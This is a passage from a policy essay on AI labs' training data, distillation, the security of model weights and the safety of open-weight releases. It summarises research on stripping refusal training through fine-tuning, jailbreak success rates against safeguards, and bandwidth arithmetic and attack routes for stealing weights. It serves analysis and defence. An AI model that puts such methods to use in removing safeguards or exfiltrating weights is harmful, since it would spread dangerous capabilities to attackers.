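The discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on Reddit posts without a licence, though Google and OpenAI had both bought one. It also alleged that Anthropic's bots had requested pages from Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had blocked them from the site. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

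Reddit did not sue Anthropic for copyright infringement, because its users own their posts. It relied on its terms of use, trespass to its computers and similar claims. Anthropic would need much the same claims against a distiller, since it does not own Claude's answers. Reddit sells access to text it did not write and wants to stop a company that took the text without paying. Anthropic has the same complaint about MiniMax. If Anthropic argues that Reddit's terms cannot control the use of other people's posts, distillers could make the same argument about Claude's answers.

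Reddit also complained that Anthropic, unlike Reddit's licensed partners, had not promised to remove posts that users delete. A lab can delete its stored copies of a post, but it cannot easily remove the post's effect on a trained model. Anthropic has the same difficulty with a distiller, because closing an account does not remove what the student model has already learned from the answers.

#### Evasion

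The distillers behave worst at this step. They allegedly used false identities, split their traffic among thousands of accounts, and returned after Anthropic banned them. Crawlers seldom need false identities, because anyone can visit an open website without identifying themselves.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser and changing its internet addresses to reach sites that had refused it. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about them. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Anthropic also obtained work without its owners' consent when it downloaded books from pirate libraries, though this did not involve fake accounts.

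#### Effect on the source

A student model does roughly the same job as its teacher. Anthropic loses revenue directly when programmers switch from Claude to a cheaper model trained on Claude's outputs. If the distiller also publishes the student's weights, anyone can use it without paying either company.

A newspaper loses readers less directly, but the loss may still be severe if it earns money from advertisements and needs the visits. Noble accepts that AI will probably disrupt publishers' businesses if people rely on summaries instead of visiting websites. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Christopher Yoo, who argues that proof that training reduced demand for a work does not by itself settle the market factor in fair use.

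### Training on users' chats

OpenAI also trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turn off a setting. Anthropic did not generally train on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it asked them to choose whether to allow it, with the switch already set to "on". People who accepted without changing it allowed Anthropic to train on their new chats and keep them for up to five years. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

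A user who leaves the training setting on pays for a subscription and also supplies training data, but the terms do not let that user train a competing model on the answers they receive. Anthropic can fairly reply that users may switch the setting off, which gives them more control than most people who wrote web pages had. But many people never change a default, as the labs surely know. A lab that asked users to switch training on would have stronger evidence that they agreed, though it would probably get far less data.

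Business customers get better treatment because they can negotiate and would leave if a lab trained on their secrets. A newspaper that uses Claude at work can therefore keep its drafts out of Anthropic's training data more easily than its published articles.

### Applying the Ross rule to both sides

Ross lost because it used Westlaw's work to build a competing product with much the same purpose. The same principle would count heavily against MiniMax if it used Claude's coding answers to build a rival coding model. Copyright law probably would not cover this, since Ross copied headnotes that Thomson Reuters owned and nobody owns Claude's answers. As a standard of fairness, though, the principle fits the labs' complaint well, and their terms are similar in that they forbid only the development of competing models.

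Many distillers do not produce a replacement for the original model. For example, a company might use Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts invoices, or a university might use them to study how models learn. Because these purposes differ from Claude's, a lab that defends its own training as transformative has little basis for objecting.

The labs would have to accept the rule when it counts against them. A chatbot that answers questions about the bridge closure competes with the newspaper to some extent, and one that answers programming questions competes with the forums where programmers used to ask them. The labs have a good defence for novels, because few people buy Claude instead of a novel. Their defence gets weaker as their products do more of what their sources do. A lab could also pay the sources it competes with, as OpenAI and Google pay Reddit, and train on everything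 else for free.

### Washington's two positions

Klaassen accuses the federal government of contradicting itself, based on two documents from September 2026. In a statement to Judge Stein, the Justice Department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, the security agencies issued an advisory condemning Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Accuses China of 'Industrial-Scale' Theft of AI Tech* had made a similar charge against the administration in April.

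The government can reply that the two documents cover different conduct. The Justice Department was defending training, while the security agencies objected to fake accounts and evasion, and accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique. This answers part of Klaassen's charge, but the agencies also complain that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money, and the Justice Department wants courts to spare American labs from paying for licences. The advisory also treats breaching a website's terms as a serious matter, yet publishers get no comparable help when labs ignore their terms.

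National security can reconcile allowing web scraping with restricting distillation, because both policies help American labs stay ahead. Just Security takes this view, arguing that the government's interest in keeping these capabilities out of the Chinese military does not depend on whether the labs behaved well towards authors. This is a coherent reason for the government to act, but it gives authors no reason to think the labs have treated them fairly, and it cannot justify banning distillation by a company in Ohio or France.

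### The labs' replies

The labs' best reply is that the distillers committed fraud. A company whose customers lie about who they are has been deceived in a way that a newspaper whose open web pages are scraped has not. War on the Rocks makes fraud its central objection and treats ordinary distillation as a legitimate method. But fraud cannot justify a ban that also covers customers who give their real names and pay.

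Anthropic's ban on sales to China complicates the argument, because a Chinese lab cannot buy access honestly and any use it makes of Claude breaks the rules, whatever it does with the answers. If the ban is justified, the labs had no right to evade it. But the ban restricts who uses Claude for national security reasons, and those would apply equally to a Chinese company that never trained a model.

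Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Training on the bridge article does not raise this concern. The concern is strongest for models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is irrelevant to answers about grammar or spreadsheets, but the terms protect those too.

Just Security adds that authors can sue American labs in American courts, while a Chinese lab is largely out of reach. The Anthropic settlement is evidence that this difference can matter. But authors still have to find out whether a lab used their work, which is often difficult, and they may lose if the judge considers the training fair use.

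The claim that a distilled model is a direct substitute is strong against MiniMax and other makers of general models, and equally strong against American companies that distil one another. Elon Musk, testifying in the lawsuit between him and OpenAI, said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Asked whether this meant his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly", according to Interconnects. In February he had accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale".

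American companies also distill Chinese models. Lambert notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, which their developers had published for others to use. He also says the labs' bans on training competing models are largely unenforced, and that before the recent Chinese cases there was only one prominent case of a lab restricting a company's accounts. The labs have mostly tolerated distillation by academics, start-ups and smaller rivals, and acted when a large foreign competitor hid its identity. A rule against fraudulent access would cover nearly all the campaigns they have complained about, and would leave honest customers free to train on answers they had bought.

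## The security argument: keeping weights from being stolen

A rule against fraudulent accounts would not stop a thief who copied the weights. The labs' security argument for secrecy starts from this risk:

1. The weights concentrate most of a model's value, and most of its danger, in one file.
2. Capable states and criminals want that file.
3. Nobody can undo the theft.
4. Therefore, a lab should guard its weights strictly, whoever supplied the training data.

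Even a newspaper with a good claim against Anthropic can accept the conclusion. If a criminal group stole Claude's weights, the newspaper would get nothing for the bridge article, and the group could harm other people.

### How much is in one file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights would therefore have avoided the $78 million and could have produced ten million tokens for under $50. The thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but an engineer can memorise that and take it out of the lab, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file.

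RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights and leave out training data. Developers often scrape that data from public sources, so they do not have exclusive control of it.

Some of a lab's value lies outside the file, though. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, study the methods and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short chat. A rival who learns the methods can use them to build the next model, whereas someone who steals the weights gets one finished model. So the claim that everything is in one file is mostly right about a model's present abilities but much less so about a lab's lead over its rivals.

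### How long a theft takes

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model contains 8 trillion bits. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can move it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
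| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

A lab can therefore use the size of the file as a defence. If it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a theft takes long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this.

Limits on outgoing traffic must still let customers' answers through. Suppose a data centre serves 10,000 customers at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token, for a total of 2 megabytes a second. If the lab capped traffic at that speed and a thief secretly used 1% of it, copying the terabyte would take about 19 months. With a million customers at once and a cap raised to match, it would take about six days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly over such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and cheap and others calling them ineffective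 and harmful to legitimate use. Judging by this arithmetic, the limits seem to work best for models with few users, including those a lab has not released. They do not stop an insider from taking the weights out of the building on a drive.

### Known leaks and thefts

In 2024 RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model's weights. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Mistral traced its leak to an employee of an early customer, and Meta's leak probably also came from someone with legitimate access.

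Both cases support the claim that nobody can undo a theft. Meta's takedown notices did not get the copies back. The loss shrinks with time because a stolen copy gets none of the lab's later improvements. Anthropic, for example, replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within about three months. But a stolen model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after the lab replaces it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 four months after the leak rather than becoming more secretive.

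The best-documented theft of AI secrets did not involve weights, as far as public accounts show. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential files in 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets about how Google designs its AI chips and combines them into supercomputers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

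In August Judge Chhabria, who had earlier ruled for Meta on fair use, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a sentence of a year less a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, including five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

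The case is good evidence that insiders will steal a lab's secrets to help a competing company, and that even an unskilled thief can take thousands of pages from Google. It is weaker evidence that governments are behind such thefts.

In spring 2026 a group got into Claude Mythos without permission. *Anthropic Claude Mythos breach humiliation*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the group guessed the model's online location from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The intruders used the model but did not steal its weights. A lab can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot do so once someone has a copy of the weights.

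The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The incentive to steal weights has also grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a stronger model that it did not then plan to release, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Theft may be the only way for outsiders to get an unreleased model.

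### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack routes in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each route was, from 1 to 5, for each of five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably feasible only for leading state hacking groups. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker and including all the measures of the levels below it.

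| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Logs of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers and off staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
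| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not serving customers |

A lab has to close every route to the weights, because guards at the door can't stop a bribed engineer from leaking them. SL3 therefore calls for two independent layers of protection, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would keep out everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

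Some labs may not have met even SL2 consistently. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

Others have since tried to turn the levels into working standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for the top level. Its web edition has 43 controls and is meant to protect against nation states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. The US standards agency, NIST, is writing security controls that cover model weights, among other components. RAND separately studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and concluded that an enforcement system needs verification and penalties as well as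 written requirements.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is easy to confuse with RAND's. It activated ASL-3 protections, which include security measures and safeguards against misuse, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For security, Anthropic had planned to require several people's approval for temporary access to weights, give researchers tools that don't access the weight file directly, and plant fake weights as traps for intruders.

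Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect despite the similar name. Ding was also an insider, though the judge's description suggests he was not a sophisticated one.

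Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, or fully automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

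In May 2026 Anthropic also postponed the first deadline for its most ambitious security research, from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could strengthen its ordinary defences. It hopes to finish most of that strengthening by July 2027. It doubted that isolated networks, the central measure of SL5, would be feasible within one to two years, and thought powerful AI might arrive in that time.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI cautiously welcomed the rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.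 His complaint is mainly about releases, but it also applies to security, since outsiders cannot inspect the defences and Anthropic redacts parts of its plans, partly to avoid helping attackers.

GovAI counts eleven other companies with similar policies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. Its 2025 versions recommended about SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind stressed that one company's security does much less good if others do not match it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases security controls on OpenAI's own ratings of a model's danger. The April 2025 version did not yet specify the controls that a model with the top rating, "Critical", would need.

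These policies weaken the case for secrecy somewhat, because by the labs' own standards they cannot be confident of keeping a determined state away from their weights. Secrecy still keeps the weights from criminals and most companies, and even a state has to spend money and risk discovery to get them.

### What the law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by following a modest plan. A developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident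 only if it leads to death or injury, so the public may never learn of other thefts.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and its voluntary code of practice spells out what that means. Companies that sign the code state which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders, and commit to reporting a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The reporting rule is stricter than California's, but a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and try to show that it complies in another way.

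### Theft compared with publication

Neither set of rules requires a developer to keep its weights secret forever. California's duty covers unreleased weights. Under the EU code, the security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it does not cover models less capable than one whose weights are already public. RAND likewise left out models whose weights don't need protection, and thought a decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

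Stealing weights is wrong partly because it takes away the developer's choice of whether to publish them. A newspaper can publish an article and still call the police if someone steals its reporters' notes. Similarly, Meta could publish Llama 2 and still object to the leak of LLaMA. Someone who thinks developers should never publish weights has to argue from the harm that public weights could do, because publishing willingly gives them to the same criminals and states that a thief might serve.

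Preventing weight theft is also a poor reason to forbid training on outputs, because distillation doesn't copy the weights. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack routes, but its main remedy at SL3 is to limit how many requests one account can make, which a lab can do without asking how customers will use the answers. If some answers would spread dangerous abilities, the lab has a reason to withhold them from every customer it has not vetted, but it has no security reason to restrict training on harmless answers.

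## The safety argument: what changes when weights are public

According to the safety argument, a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses control of the model. Anyone can train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy, and the developer can neither take the copies back nor see what people do with them. This is a strong reason to withhold a model that would give attackers an ability they lack, but a weak reason to withhold the many older models whose weights the labs also keep secret.

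### What a developer gives up

A closed lab guards against customers who want help with a cyberattack by training its model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and closing the accounts of people who misuse the service. If someone gets around these safeguards, the lab can repair them, and if the model proves too dangerous, the lab can withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers permanently lose all these options when they publish the weights.

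Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and it is easy to undo. Developers usually add it after the model has learned most of what it knows, so it mainly changes how the model responds and leaves the knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can continue the training and reward the model for complying. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps or fewer, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. One of the best protections also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained a protected model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove safeguards without meaning to.

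Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are public. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can watch for misuse. But a determined attacker can rent machines and run the model privately.

Closed models' safeguards also fail, as researchers showed by extracting novels from Claude and GPT-4.1. But a closed lab can respond to such failures.

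### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers simulated an attack on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by training it further with OpenAI's best methods. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could not train such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training.

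The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Even so, the trained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training helped very little. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without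 hints.

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss model did not reach High either. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

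OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to like this answer. But one flaw in the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training. Other flaws could hide some danger, since the researchers' training sets were small and most of the tests measured harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

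### Marginal risk

OpenAI's decision relied heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Those tools include search engines, textbooks, other open-weight models, and closed models whose safeguards an attacker can get around. If a criminal can already download a model that writes malicious software just as well, releasing another adds little risk.

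The weakness of this standard is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 4 points higher on a test of a dangerous skill than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after five releases the best model available to attackers scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, the harm a model could do regardless of what else is available.

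The choice of baseline matters just as much. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot can easily meet this aim, because American labs have stronger closed models. But attackers can use those models only through services with safeguards, so a better baseline is the strongest model they can run without safeguards.

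### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer might avoid the problem by never teaching the model anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. About 8% of the documents in the main training stage contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, while another version then used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

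The filtered models did much worse on questions about such knowledge, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for about 17 hours on two graphics processors, to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier protections had withstood.

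Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous text that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second protection helped prevent this, but no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The models were tiny by current standards, and the questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

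The amount of data removed seems to matter. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose data had not been cut in the same way.

Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding skills. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so, although neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro might have done even better without the filtering. But attacking software mostly involves reading code and finding mistakes in it, which any good programming model can do.

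### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

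GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model also refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The wording of the requests may explain some of the difference between CAISI's and SaferAI's results. CAISI tested the model as Z.ai had released it, but anyone who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

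Tests of Kimi K3 in July were more reassuring. British and American government evaluators gave it an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 about three months later, so such results don't stay reassuring for long.

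### How long secrecy delays attackers

If open-weight models eventually match every closed one, keeping weights secret delays the spread of dangerous abilities but does not prevent it. In that case, the length of the delay is a fair measure of what secrecy achieves.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index of model ability to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

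Other estimates differ mainly because they test different abilities. Edwards and Emberson (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, averaged the general gap since January in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their colleagues Lee and Barry (2026) looked only at hacking, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares benchmarks with public questions to ones with secret questions.

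| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

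The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and raise its model's score without making it more useful to an attacker. But all these estimates count from the day a closed model became available, and the labs may have had models with the same abilities for months before that.

AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking narrowed before holding roughly steady in late 2026. The cost also fell. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

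A single lab's secrecy creates this delay only if its model is better than every model whose weights are already public. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index in December, the delay would immediately fall to almost nothing, but publishing a model that K3.1 Pro already beats would not change it.

### What defenders can do in six months

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the delay by giving Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got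 past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but CAISI also judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Finding a vulnerability helps only if users receive the fix. Many projects publish the fixed code before they send out the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 try this with the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders can use a six-month lead to search their software for vulnerabilities with the strongest closed models, shorten the time between fix and update, and replace systems that nobody maintains.

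By July 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was encouraging organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences, and AISI thinks the short lag strengthens the case for that advice. Basic precautions also help against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that arguing over access to the strongest closed models is now pointless because open-weight models are so close behind. That goes too far if defenders use the months before open-weight models catch up, but it is closer to the truth for organisations that will not update their systems even in six years.

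Biology is a harder case because new vaccines and protective equipment take much longer than a software fix, which a company can send to a billion devices in a week. Six months may therefore be too short to prepare for a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. This gives developers more reason to withhold such a model, and to filter the training data of any model whose weights they plan to publish.

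### The case for openness

Researchers outside the labs can study a model much more closely if they have its weights. Because Meta had published Llama's weights, Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of *Harry Potter* the model had stored. AISI staff use open weights for some of their safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained on filtered data so that others could study how leaving out part of the data changes a model's workings and behaviour.

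Open weights also lower prices and make users less dependent on AI companies. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A newspaper could run an open-weight model on its own computers to search leaked documents without sending them to Anthropic. No company could later withdraw the newspaper's copy or change how it behaves.

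Public weights also help defenders. After a security breach at Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked their requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A filter cannot easily distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Closed labs can reduce this problem by vetting customers, but then a few companies decide who counts as a defender.

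That concentration of power is the deepest objection to secrecy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people have built without asking a large lab, including speech models for the Māori language, an app that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves without a phone signal, and a Swiss public model released with its training data and code. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but its examples are good. None of them requires a frontier model, so a lab can withhold its strongest model without preventing them. The objection has more force against a lab whose best model can do what no public model can, because the lab then controls an ability that governments, rivals and critics lack, but safety is also a better reason for secrecy in that case. Giving outside researchers and public bodies supervised access is a partial answer, because it spreads some of the power without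 giving attackers the weights.

### Which models the argument covers

Before withholding a model on safety grounds, a lab should ask whether the weights would give attackers a dangerous ability they cannot already get without safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2's weights very probably would. The model is ahead of every open-weight model in general ability, and some of its safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology are probably outside the weights, as they were for Fable 5.

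The risk of publishing models a few months older is harder to judge and can differ by subject. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking in June 2026, so publishing Opus 4.6 now would probably add little hacking risk. CAISI's biology test measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions but did not check whether the answers were right. Anthropic would need to compare the two models in biology before it could call Opus 4.6 safe to publish. It would also have to repeat OpenAI's experiment by training Opus 4.6 as an attacker would, because a model that scores badly at first may improve a great deal with training.

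Safety is a poor reason to withhold the weights of most models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI rated o3 below its High level in hacking and biology even when o3's refusals were removed or rarely triggered, and open-weight models have since overtaken it. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were weaker still. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, a model that fits on a home computer's graphics card matches the best models within a year of their release. An attacker would gain little from the weights of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because better models are free to download.

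A lab may have commercial reasons to keep an older model's weights secret, since they could reveal methods it still uses. But if Anthropic withholds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights for safety, it should be able to name a dangerous task that the model, once fine-tuned for misuse, would do better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

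## The commercial argument: recovering the cost of training

A lab with no safety reason to withhold an old model may still have a commercial one. Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. If anyone could copy them, competitors would sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and the lab would never earn back what it spent on training. A lab that expected this would not pay to train the model.

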